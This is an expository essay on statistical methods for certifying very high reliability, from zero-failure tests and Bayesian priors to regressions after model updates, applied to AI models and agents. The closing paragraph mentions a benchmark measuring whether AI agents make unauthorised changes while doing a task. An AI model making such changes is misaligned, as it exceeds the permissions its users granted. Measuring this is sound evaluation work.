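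*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports success in all 604 cases, which supports a success rate of at least 99.51 percent, or 2.3 nines. The system it describes translates written requirements into SysML v2, a language engineers use to model complex systems, and revises each draft until checking software finds no errors. Each case pairs a prompt with one of four AI models, so if every model received the same prompts, there were only 151 different ones. If the models also tended to fail on the same prompts, the evidence would be weaker than 604 independent trials. In the extreme case, where the models always succeed or fail together, it would support a success rate of only at least 98 percent.

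### Allowing a few failures

A single failure ends a zero-failure test, but testers can plan to accept one or two failures if they run more trials. The exact method dates from 1934 and bears the names of the statisticians Clopper and Pearson. For k failures in n trials, their upper limit on the failure probability is the value u at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability α:

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed over i from 0 to k

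When k = 0, this reduces to the zero-failure formula. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the method to control policies that an AI system learned by trial and error in a simulator. Certifying a failure probability of at most 5 percent with 90 percent confidence takes 45 episodes with no failures, or 77 with one failure.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) uses the fact that the upper limit is at or below the target exactly when a system at the target would have had that few failures or fewer with a probability of at most α. Testers can therefore decide in advance how many failures they will accept, and use the binomial formula to calculate how often a system of any given quality would pass. The table uses 95 percent confidence, and its last two columns are for the test of 99.9 percent.

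| Failures accepted | Trials for 99.9% | Trials for 99.99% | Trials for 99.999% | Chance of passing at half the failure limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 47,437 | 474,385 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 62,956 | 629,578 | 39% | 97% |

A system whose true failure probability equals the limit meets the requirement but passes each of these tests only 5 percent of the time. A system with half that failure probability still fails the zero-failure test 78 percent of the time. Even a system with a true reliability of four nines has about one chance in four of failing a test for three nines. To pass that test 95 percent of the time, a system would need a failure probability 58 times lower than the limit, which is almost five nines.

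Butler and Finelli call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The shortest zero-failure test that limits the consumer's risk to 5 percent doesn't limit the producer's risk. Allowing up to two failures more than doubles the number of trials, but for a system with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit, it cuts the producer's risk from 26 to 3 percent.

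Controlling both risks takes far more trials when the system is only slightly better than required. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on test planning for AI systems, considers a system whose failure probability is about half the limit. Keeping both risks at 5 percent would take about 31,400 trials for three nines, with up to 22 failures accepted. If the failure probability were only 10 percent below the limit, it would take about a million trials. A developer who needs to demonstrate three nines therefore has good reason to build a system with four nines.

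Testers also have to set the number of trials and allowed failures before they see the results. Suppose they plan 2,995 trials, see one failure and extend the test to the 4,742 trials that would have allowed for one. A system exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. Repeating the whole test is worse, because such a system has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

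*CORE-RL* suggests adding trials in stages for as long as certification still looks possible. This saves trials on systems that are unlikely to pass, but if each stage offers another chance to pass, testers need confidence limits that account for repeated looks at the data. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses such limits, which remain valid whenever the tester stops and raise the number of trials by only a small factor.

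### What perfect working shows in Bayesian terms

A buyer usually wants to know how likely a particular system is to work, and a confidence level is not that probability. Littlewood and Strigini therefore prefer a Bayesian approach, in which the assessor states a belief about the failure rate before the test, called the prior, and updates it with the results. This gives a probability for the event the buyer cares about, such as getting through the next 1,000 hours without a failure. The drawback is that the assessor has to choose the prior.

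Littlewood and Strigini first try a prior that stands for ignorance. They assume that the system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, and treat all values of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, low rates have become more plausible than high ones, in proportion to exp(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over all possible rates gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

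If t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a system that has run without failure for some time has even odds of lasting that long again. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000, a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000 and a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million. An assessor with no other evidence would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the system even odds of lasting another billion.

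The result agrees closely with the rule of three. With this prior, the probability that λ is higher than 3/t₀ is e⁻³, or 5 percent. Littlewood and Strigini find that the Bayesian and classical methods generally agree to within a factor of ten, unless the assessor starts with very strong beliefs.

More than one prior can represent ignorance, however, and the choice matters most when no failures have occurred. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to low failure rates. It gives even odds of lasting another 3t₀, three times as long as under Littlewood and Strigini's prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting advice in this situation, and recommends using whatever real information the assessor has.

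Littlewood and Strigini go on to ask how much real information an assessor would need. In their example, the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the system has run for 1,000 hours without failing. They describe the prior with two numbers, a and b, which work roughly like a record of a failures in b hours. The formula becomes

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

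To meet the requirement, this probability must be at least one half when t is a million. For two priors that just achieve this, nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. With a = 0.11 and b = 837, an assessor already gave the system a 45.8 percent chance of lasting a million hours before the test, and the test raised this to 50 percent. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance before the test was already 49.9 percent.

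The 1,000-hour test adds so little because good and very good systems are almost equally likely to pass it. A system that averages 100,000 hours to failure passes 99 percent of the time, and one that averages a million hours passes 99.9 percent of the time. Passing is strong evidence that a system doesn't fail every 100 hours on average, but it hardly helps distinguish between those two.

Kaur's analysis of AI safety tests shows the same pattern. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a model produces harmful output on 1 percent of prompts or on 0.5 percent. After 520 prompts with no harmful output, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to 7 percent. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to 44 percent, and a single harmful output in the 520 would have raised it to 61 percent.

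A strong prior is legitimate if good evidence supports it, such as a long record with very similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a software developer's methods alone can justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, a later technique, the assessor specifies only part of a prior and assumes the worst about the rest.

### Life testing and faster-than-real-time testing

For the strictest requirements, the length of the test becomes absurd. Butler and Finelli worked this out for flight-control software that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. They considered life testing, the traditional method for hardware, in which engineers run several copies of a product under real conditions and wait for failures. If μ is the average time to failure and engineers replace each copy that fails, n copies produce r failures in an expected time of

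μ × r/n

The requirement corresponds to a mean time to failure, μ, of about 10 billion hours. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114,000 years. Even 10,000 copies would take about 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant flight systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. One failure is very little evidence. A zero-failure test at 95 percent confidence would take three times as long, or about 340,000 years with ten copies.

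Butler and Finelli describe one exception. The calculation assumes that a test takes as long as real use, but some systems spend most of their time waiting for input, and testers can leave out the waiting. If the system receives K inputs per hour in use, each test input takes R hours, and the system may fail with probability P over a mission of t hours, the expected wait for the first failure is about

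R × K × t / P

The table gives the results for a ten-hour mission with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, if testing each input takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in real use | Expected time to first failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A system that receives one input a month can be tested in 16 days because it has so few opportunities to fail. A ten-hour mission contains 0.014 inputs on average, so the system can fail on about one input in 14 million and still meet the requirement.

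Butler and Finelli do not think the exception helps much. The application determines how often inputs arrive, and a flight-control system needs about ten a second. Systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, so R tends to rise as K falls. Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

A developer can test an AI system faster than flight controls by running thousands of copies on rented computers. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per run by sampling alone takes about three billion failure-free runs. At one second per run, that is 95 years on one computer but only 35 days on 1,000. The copies need different inputs, though, since a thousand runs on the same input test only that input. Three billion realistic inputs with known right answers are much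 harder to obtain than the computing time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* reports that even for far smaller tests, obtaining enough labelled data usually takes a very long time, so it recommends combining the method with simulation.

Whether the exception applies to an AI system therefore depends mostly on how long each task takes and how hard it is to grade. A model that sorts images is quick to run, and its testers may already know the right answers. An agent that works for a day on each task fits Butler and Finelli's warning because, although it receives few inputs, each takes a long time to run and check.

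### The price of 30,000 trials

A claim of four nines takes about 30,000 failure-free trials at 95 percent confidence. The table compares the cost of these trials for a classification that takes one second and an agent task that takes a day. It assumes that computing costs $0.001 per classification and $50 per agent task. It also assumes that a worker paid $30 an hour checks each classification in ten seconds, and that an expert paid $100 an hour needs four hours to grade each agent task.

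| | One-second classification | Day-long agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Running time with one copy | 8.3 hours | 82 years |
| Running time with 1,000 copies | 30 seconds | 30 days |
| Computing cost | $30 | $1.5 million |
| Grading time | 83 hours | 120,000 hours |
| Grading cost | $2,500 | $12 million |
| Total cost | about $2,500 | $13.5 million |

One person can check the classifications in about two weeks, but grading the agent's work would occupy 67 experts for a year. Allowing up to two failures, so that a good agent is unlikely to fail the test by bad luck, more than doubles the cost to about $28 million. A zero-failure test would cost $1.35 million for three nines and $135 million for five nines.

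These figures leave out the cost of writing the tasks. Repeated runs of one task add little evidence, so the company would need close to 30,000 different tasks, each typical of what its customers ask for. If an expert took four hours to write each one, that would add $12 million.

Automatic grading removes most of the cost when a program can check the result reliably, such as by confirming that a payment went to the right account. Computing would still cost $1.5 million, but no experts would have to read the output. But if the grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in 1,000, it will report about 30 failures even for a perfect agent, and people will have to recheck them. If it misses one real failure in five, a test with no reported failures supports a limit of only one failure in 8,000, rather than one in 10,000.

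### Very low error rates in face recognition

In face recognition, testers do measure error rates of one in a million. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms in a programme it used to call the Face Recognition Vendor Test. The ongoing version of the test produced its first report in June 2017. NIST has since split the programme into one part for recognising people and another for other analysis of faces, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*.

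In the one-to-one test, an algorithm compares two photos, gives them a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It makes a false match when it matches photos of two different people, and a false non-match when it fails to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so NIST sets the threshold to give a chosen false match rate and then measures how many true matches the algorithm misses.

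*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) gives the amounts of data to the nearest power of ten.

| Photos | Number of photos | Comparisons of different people | Comparisons of the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photos | 100,000 | 10 billion | 10,000 |
| Police mugshots | 1 million | 100 million | 1 million |

There are so many comparisons because testers can pair each photo with many others. Grading takes almost no effort, since NIST already has a record of who is in each photo and a computer can check whether a match is right. Few AI tasks offer both this many test cases and such easy grading.

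By the rule of three, 10 billion independent comparisons without a false match would support a rate below 3 in 10 billion. Grother and colleagues say the lowest rate they can measure is somewhat higher because they reuse images, so the comparisons are not independent. A blurred photo that resembles many faces can cause errors in thousands of comparisons. If NIST used each of the 100,000 visa photos only once, it would have 50,000 pairs, and a perfect result would only support a false match rate below 6 in 100,000. The measurement of one in a million therefore depends on reused photos still providing a good deal of new information. That is plausible, since any two comparisons usually have no photo in common, but the number of comparisons alone does not prove it.

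The test has far less data on missed matches. At a false match rate of one in a million, the best algorithm on visa photos in March 2020 missed 0.26 percent of true matches, so it had six nines of reliability against false matches but only 2.6 against missed ones. At the looser rate of one in 10,000, it missed only 0.03 percent, but with about 10,000 comparisons between photos of the same person, that figure is based on roughly three errors.

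The rates also depend on which people the testers pair. For the visa photos, Grother and colleagues mostly paired people at random, and most such pairs are easy to tell apart. When they set the threshold using pairs of people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, the same algorithm's misses rose from 0.03 to 0.15 percent at a false match rate of one in 10,000. Poor images increase misses much more. Another leading algorithm missed 0.27 percent of true matches on visa photos at the one-in-a-million setting, but 37 percent on images from child exploitation investigations, even at a much looser false match rate of 1 percent.

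NIST's one-to-one test still uses a default false match rate of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the programme has tested more than 350 algorithms. Iris ID's entry ranked 112th on photos taken at border crossings and missed 1.08 percent of true matches at that false match rate.

Brendan Klare of the face recognition company ROC thinks the default false match rate is no longer strict enough to separate the best algorithms. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025) proposes rates of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ and acknowledges that testing at these rates would require a lot of data. The 100 million mugshot comparisons could not confirm a rate of 10⁻⁸, since even with no false matches they would support an upper bound of only 3 × 10⁻⁸.

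Klare also asks whether some of the remaining errors in the mugshot test are mistakes in the records rather than in the algorithms, especially where all the top algorithms give the same "wrong" answer. Mistakes in the records matter more as the error rate falls. In 10 billion comparisons, a false match rate of 10⁻⁸ means 100 errors. If 100 people were in the data under two names, with one photo under each, a perfect algorithm would correctly match their photos, but the test would count 100 errors.

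## What happens to the evidence when failures are fixed or the model is replaced

A zero-failure test gives evidence about one version of a system. Developers usually fix the fault behind a failure, and the earlier trials then describe a version that nobody will use. Suppose a system fails on trial 7,000 of 10,000, and the developers repair it and finish the test without another failure. The repaired version has passed 3,000 trials, just enough for three nines at 95 percent confidence. The 6,999 earlier successes count only if the repair broke nothing else. Engineers have tried to get more evidence from such trials, mostly by extrapolating the trend or by arguing that the new version is no worse than the old one.

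### Reliability growth models

A reliability growth model extrapolates the trend in a program's reliability as its faults are fixed. Developers run the program until it fails, fix the fault, run it again and record how long each run lasted. If the fixes work, the runs tend to get longer. A curve fitted to the run lengths gives an estimate of the program's current reliability and a forecast of how further fixes would improve it. The method saves testing because the estimate includes the expected benefit of the latest fix before anyone has tested it.

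Improvement slows because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Suppose a program has three faults, which cause failures on one input in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Testers should find the most frequent fault after about 100 inputs, and fixing it cuts the failure probability from 1.11 to 0.11 percent. The next fault takes about 1,000 inputs to find, and fixing it leaves 0.01 percent. The rarest takes about 10,000 inputs, and fixing it removes only the remaining 0.01 percent.

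Littlewood and Strigini show the same pattern in test data from a command and control system.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between failures 40 and 130, the mean time to failure grew by a factor of 3.7, while the total test time grew by a factor of 11.7. If that trend continued, gaining a full nine would take about 80 times as much testing. This is a rough extrapolation from one program, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing diminishing returns.

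They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A program with a thousand such faults would fail every five years, and fixing one of them would lengthen that interval by less than two days.

Most reliability growth models assume that every fix works, or average out the setbacks. Littlewood and Strigini object that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm it can do. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, which is the testing the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

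It is also uncertain which forecasting model to use. Littlewood and Strigini recommend comparing each model's past forecasts with what the program did next. According to Shape of Code's *good enough*, a blog post on the history of these models, there is too little data to be confident that any of them predicts consistently better than the others. For driverless cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers have to take over.

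### How long the last bug takes to find

Butler and Finelli asked whether a growth model could support the failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input that their flight-control example requires. They used data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In the program labelled A1, the failure probability was 98 percent per input at the first stage of debugging, 0.26 percent at the third and 0.077 percent at the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

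ln(pᵢ) = 0.2358 − 1.415 × i

Here pᵢ is the probability that bug i causes a failure on a given input. Each fix cuts the failure probability to about a quarter, and the line drops below the target once developers have removed 23 bugs. Bug 23 would cause a failure once in about 10¹⁴ inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take 340,000 years on average.

The other five programs would need between 9 and 58 fixes, and the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. The waits are this long because the last bug that developers must remove causes failures only slightly more often than the target allows. Even for a system that receives one input a minute and is allowed to fail once in a billion hours, testing at 1,000 times the speed of real use would take 42 years to reveal A1's last bug.

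Even these figures depend on an optimistic forecast. The fitted line gives 0.026 percent at the sixth stage, a third of the measured value, and Butler and Finelli had to extend it across another eleven orders of magnitude.

### Karpathy's "march of nines"

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has a rule of thumb that sounds more encouraging. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called progress in self-driving "a march of nines" and said that "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demo that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy recalled an almost perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014, and said a product took so much longer because of the remaining nines. He guessed that the team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years.

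This is consistent with Butler and Finelli's extrapolation, in which each nine takes ten times as long as the one before, because engineering work and testing are different quantities. In the example with three faults, each of the first two fixes adds about one nine. If every fault takes a week to diagnose and repair, each of those nines takes about a week of work, while the number of inputs needed to expose the fault grows tenfold. The line fitted to A1 shows the same pattern, with about 1.6 fixes per nine at every level of reliability.

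Each additional nine takes the same amount of calendar time only if testing or use grows tenfold each time. A carmaker with a growing fleet could manage this for a while. If the fleet stayed the same size and took two years to expose the failures that must be fixed to gain one nine, it would need 20 years for the next.

There is little evidence that each nine takes the same amount of work. In Littlewood and Strigini's data, the 40 fixes after failure 40 added 0.23 of a nine and the next 40 added 0.26, which fits Karpathy's rule. In A1, two fixes took the program from the first stage to the third and added 2.6 nines, but the next three fixes added only 0.5. Neither dataset includes the hours spent on each fix, and rare failures may be harder to reproduce and diagnose.

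Karpathy's experience cannot settle the question either, because two or three nines are too few to distinguish a straight line from a curve, and he did not say whether he was measuring reliability per mile, per trip or per manoeuvre. A proper test would need the engineering hours, miles and failures for each release, with the same definition of failure and the same mix of roads throughout. If Karpathy is right, the logarithm of the failure rate should fall in a straight line as engineering hours increase. Measuring a rate to within about 20 percent takes roughly 100 failures, so at one failure per million miles, measuring a single point on that line would take about 100 million miles of driving.

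### Regressions after a model update

In ordinary software, a fix changes particular lines of code, and engineers can often work out which functions depend on them. Developers usually fix a learned model by training it further, which adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. A correction to its answers about tax can therefore change its answers about billing. The earlier trials tested only the old model, so someone has to run them again to find out how reliable the new one is.

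A negative flip is a question that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts negative flips in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

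| Update | GSM8K: change in accuracy | GSM8K: right answers lost | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy | MMLU-Pro: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +3.1 points | 2.6% | +2.1 points | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +4.8 points | 8.1% | −0.6 points | 29.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +12.7 points | 23.6% | +1.8 points | 28.3% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +9.2 points | 4.2% | +8.2 points | 27.4% |
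| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +35.6 points | 4.9% | +14.2 points | 24.7% |

Some of the correct answers lost on MMLU-Pro were probably lucky guesses, because the models had to answer without working through the question and the old versions were right only 28 to 42 percent of the time. On maths and code, however, the old model's confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers the update would lose.

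The smallest loss in the table is still large by the standards of reliability engineering. Qwen2.5 solved 1,196 of the GSM8K problems in Sheng and Lu's comparison, and Qwen3 got 31 of those wrong. If a company had used those 1,196 problems as its acceptance test, Qwen2.5 would have had a perfect score, and the rule of three would have put its failure probability below about 0.25 percent. Qwen3, which is better overall, fails on 2.6 percent of them.

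Newer commercial models also show regressions. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade the relevance of passages to search queries from 0 to 3 and compared the grades with human ones. They changed the model but kept the instructions the same. With the simpler of their two sets of instructions, the regression rate was 2.3 percent when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash, and 28.0 percent when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini.

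Yu and colleagues describe these rates as shares of the older model's correct grades, but this cannot be right for the GPT update. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, from about 58 to 37 percent, and losing 28 percent of the correct grades would have lowered it by only 16 points. The rates make sense as shares of all grades, in which case GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of the answers its predecessor had graded correctly, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 5 percent. Some of the smaller figure may be random variation between runs, since Yu and colleagues checked that overall accuracy was stable when they repeated a run but didn't check whether individual grades changed.

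This result also matters for testing because many companies use a model as the grader. If a company updates its grader, an unchanged system can appear to improve or get worse.

Developers can reduce negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists two common methods: distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, and combining several models. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of their three examples, because the old model also gets wrong some questions that the new one would have answered correctly.

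### The "proven in use" argument

Safety standards such as IEC 61508 allow manufacturers to argue that a component is "proven in use", meaning its record in service shows it is reliable enough. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a typical case. A client wants to use an existing operating system for a SIL 3 function, which may fail at most once in 10 million hours, and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure, more than the 30 million needed for 95 percent confidence.

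Ladkin and Littlewood warn that just entering the hours into the calculation generally won't work, because the calculation is valid only under strict conditions. The future mix of inputs must be identical to the past one. The users must have detected and recorded every failure. The likelihood of failure must be constant over time, and nothing left over from one run may affect the next. The record must be free of hidden influences from the surroundings.

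Two of their examples show how a good record can mislead. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If that combination never came up in the old use but occasionally does in the new one, the software will fail despite its record. In the other example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

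An AI assistant would have difficulty meeting any of these conditions. Its users ask new kinds of questions and overlook many wrong answers, and if it remembers earlier conversations, one demand affects the next. Retraining also changes the likelihood of failure. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that the standards' criteria, such as a minimum period of use, can prevent developers from quickly improving a model by retraining it. A developer who wants to use a long record as evidence has to keep the model unchanged while the record accumulates.

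For a popular service, though, the main difficulty is finding out which demands failed, not getting enough of them. At a million demands a day, a new version receives the 30,000 needed for a claim of four nines in 43 minutes. A robot or a car accumulates experience far more slowly, so the record it loses with each update takes longer to rebuild. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, write that repeating substantial operational testing for every new version of a driverless car seems unaffordable.

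### What earlier evidence is worth after an update

Assessors often either reuse the old evidence in full or throw it all away. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out a position in between. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system's failure probability is p and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. In the worst case that fits these beliefs, the new system's expected failure probability is

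1 − c(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this comes to 0.10. The old system had three nines, but the assessor can credit the new system with only one nine, because they see a 10 percent chance that it is worse and have no evidence of how much worse.

Even a few tests of the new system can greatly lower its worst-case failure probability. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system's failure probability was at most 0.001, and 90 percent sure that the new system is no worse, the worst case is 0.11 before any tests. It falls to 0.005 after ten demands without a failure and to 0.00104 after 1,000. More tests without a failure cannot bring it below 0.001 unless the assessor believes something stronger about the old system, for instance that it may have had no faults, which nobody could believe of a language model with known errors.

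The old record mainly reduces the need for early testing. An assessor who ignored it and started by treating every failure probability as equally likely would expect a failure probability of 0.083 after ten demands without a failure. After 1,000 such demands, the assessor would expect 0.001, about the same as with the old record.

Whether 90 percent confidence is reasonable depends on the task. Accuracy rose in 29 of Sheng and Lu's 30 comparisons across six benchmarks. In Yu and colleagues' grading task, accuracy fell in about a third of the updates when they used the simpler instructions and the older of two datasets. Even when a new model is no worse overall, serious failures may have replaced harmless ones.

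Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much evidence carries over when a driverless car moves from winter to summer conditions. In their example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter replace about 120 in summer. The example assumes 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and the car's software stays the same. They leave software updates to future work, so the result does not apply to a retrained model.

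The test material carries over better than the results. A company would pay only once to write the 30,000 day-long agent tasks priced earlier, but running and grading them for monthly updates would cost $162 million a year, or $18 million if a program could do the grading. Reusing the tasks is safe only as long as the developers don't train the model on them.

If an update replaces only one part of a larger system, more of the evidence may still apply. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that engineers may need to recheck only the new component if it still interacts with the other parts as agreed. For a learned component, they would first have to show that the retrained model does so.

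## Why a good test result may not carry over to real use

Showing four nines of reliability at 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, but that number is enough only if several assumptions hold. The inputs have to be a random sample of real demands, the trials have to be independent, and the grader has to be right. The system also has to behave the same way in use as in the test, and nobody can be choosing inputs to make it fail. If one of these assumptions is false, running more trials usually doesn't help, because the extra trials have the same flaw.

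### Demands that the test leaves out

Suppose 1 percent of real demands are of a kind that the testers never tried, and the system fails on 5 percent of them. These demands alone cause 5 failures in every 10,000, so the success rate cannot exceed 99.95 percent, or 3.3 nines, even if the system passed a million trials. If w is the share of demands of untested kinds, and the system fails with probability p on the tested kinds and q on the untested ones, its overall failure probability is

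(1 − w)p + wq

The test gives no information about q, the failure rate on untested kinds of demand, so a cautious assessor would set it to 1. A claim of four nines would then require w, the share of real demands that are of an untested kind, to be at most 1 in 10,000. To establish that with 95 percent confidence, testers would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen real demands and find none of an untested kind, which can be as large a sample as the test itself needs.

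A rule named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives a quick estimate of how much a sample has missed. Testers sort a log of real demands into kinds, count the kinds that appear exactly once, and divide that count by the total number of demands. If 60 kinds appear once in a log of 30,000 demands, about 0.2 percent of future demands will be of kinds not in the log.

Many test sets are not random samples of any population. According to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024), researchers usually build image datasets by choosing categories, often deciding how many images each should have, and filling them from search engines or with their own cameras. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, and it is reliable only under strict conditions, such as nearly random selection within each category. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed the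 danger with a hand-picked sample of Italian towns, which gave poor results for characteristics the selectors had not controlled.

If a test has a different mix of inputs from real use, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. Suppose a model misreads 0.01 percent of daylight photos and 1 percent of dark ones. If 20 percent of real photos are dark but only 2 percent of test photos are, the test will show a failure rate of about 0.03 percent, even with ten million photos, while the rate in real use is about 0.21 percent.

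A service that can draw test cases at random from its own logs has a statistical basis for judging a model by its test accuracy. Goldman and Tsotsos are too pessimistic for this case. They conclude that there is little statistical basis for judging a model by its accuracy on held-out images, and they recommend examining how it makes decisions instead. But they allow a similar exception, in which every X-ray taken at a hospital in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, provided that the images change little from year to year. A new product has no such log, and people may ask an improved model for things they never asked the old one.

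Language models can also have serious weaknesses that are narrow and hard to guess in advance. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, noticed that a few models made mistakes when a question asked which of two events happened second. They generated more questions of the same form. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small, all now old models, each failed on over 85 percent of them, while other models answered them without difficulty. If one request in 1,000 took this form, those three models could be at most about 99.9 percent reliable, yet a test of a few hundred questions would probably include no question of this kind.

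Rewording a familiar request can lower an agent's success rate. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a results page for the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, lists robustness scores for reworded requests that range from 0.77 to 1.00 across 13 agents. The median is 0.89, so the median agent lost about a ninth of its successes. The agents succeeded on only 21 to 59 percent of the tasks to begin with, and a more capable agent may lose less. But an agent with three nines that lost the same share would fall from 99.9 percent to about 89 percent, slightly less than one nine.

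The tasks a system faces can also change after it is tested. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over half of the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, changed within a year. If each task had the same chance of changing every day, about 1 percent would change in the first five days. Most changes may be harmless, but four nines allows only one failure in 10,000 tasks. A system that failed more than one in 100 of the changed tasks would miss that target, even if it handled every other task correctly.

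### Test items built from the same template

Testers can produce many items cheaply by writing a template and varying the names, numbers and wording. If a system fails on one version, however, it is more likely to fail on the others, so the items are not independent trials. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between results on two items from the same template. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. For 300 templates with 100 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so the 30,000 items are equivalent to about 600 independent trials. A perfect score then supports a failure probability of 0.5 percent, or 2.3 nines instead of four.

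More variants add little once each template has a few.

| Variants of each of 300 templates | Total items | Worth in independent trials, correlation 0.5 | Worth in independent trials, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 545 | 1,579 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 594 | 2,752 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 599 | 2,973 |

The equivalent number of independent trials cannot exceed the number of templates divided by the correlation between results from the same template. At a correlation of 0.5, testers would need about 15,000 templates to get the equivalent of 30,000 independent trials.

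The formula comes from the study of averages, so applying it to a zero-failure test takes some care. It fits well if a system never fails on most templates and fails on half the variants of a few. Testing a hundred variants of a bad template would then almost always reveal the problem, but the test has to include that template, which is why the number of templates matters so much. If failure rates on the bad templates instead ranged from very low to very high, the same correlation could make a perfect score equivalent to about 1,550 independent trials, still far below 30,000. Testers also can't estimate the correlation without failures to compare, so they have to take it from earlier versions of the system or assume a cautious value.

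*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether agents make unauthorised changes while doing a job. Its benchmark has 201 tasks built from 47 templates, four or five from each, and its statistical analysis resamples whole templates rather than single tasks. If results for tasks from the same template had a correlation of 0.5, the 201 tasks would be worth about 76 independent trials. An agent that made no unauthorised changes in the test could then still have a failure probability of about 4 percent on such tasks, compared with 1.5 percent if all the tasks were independent.

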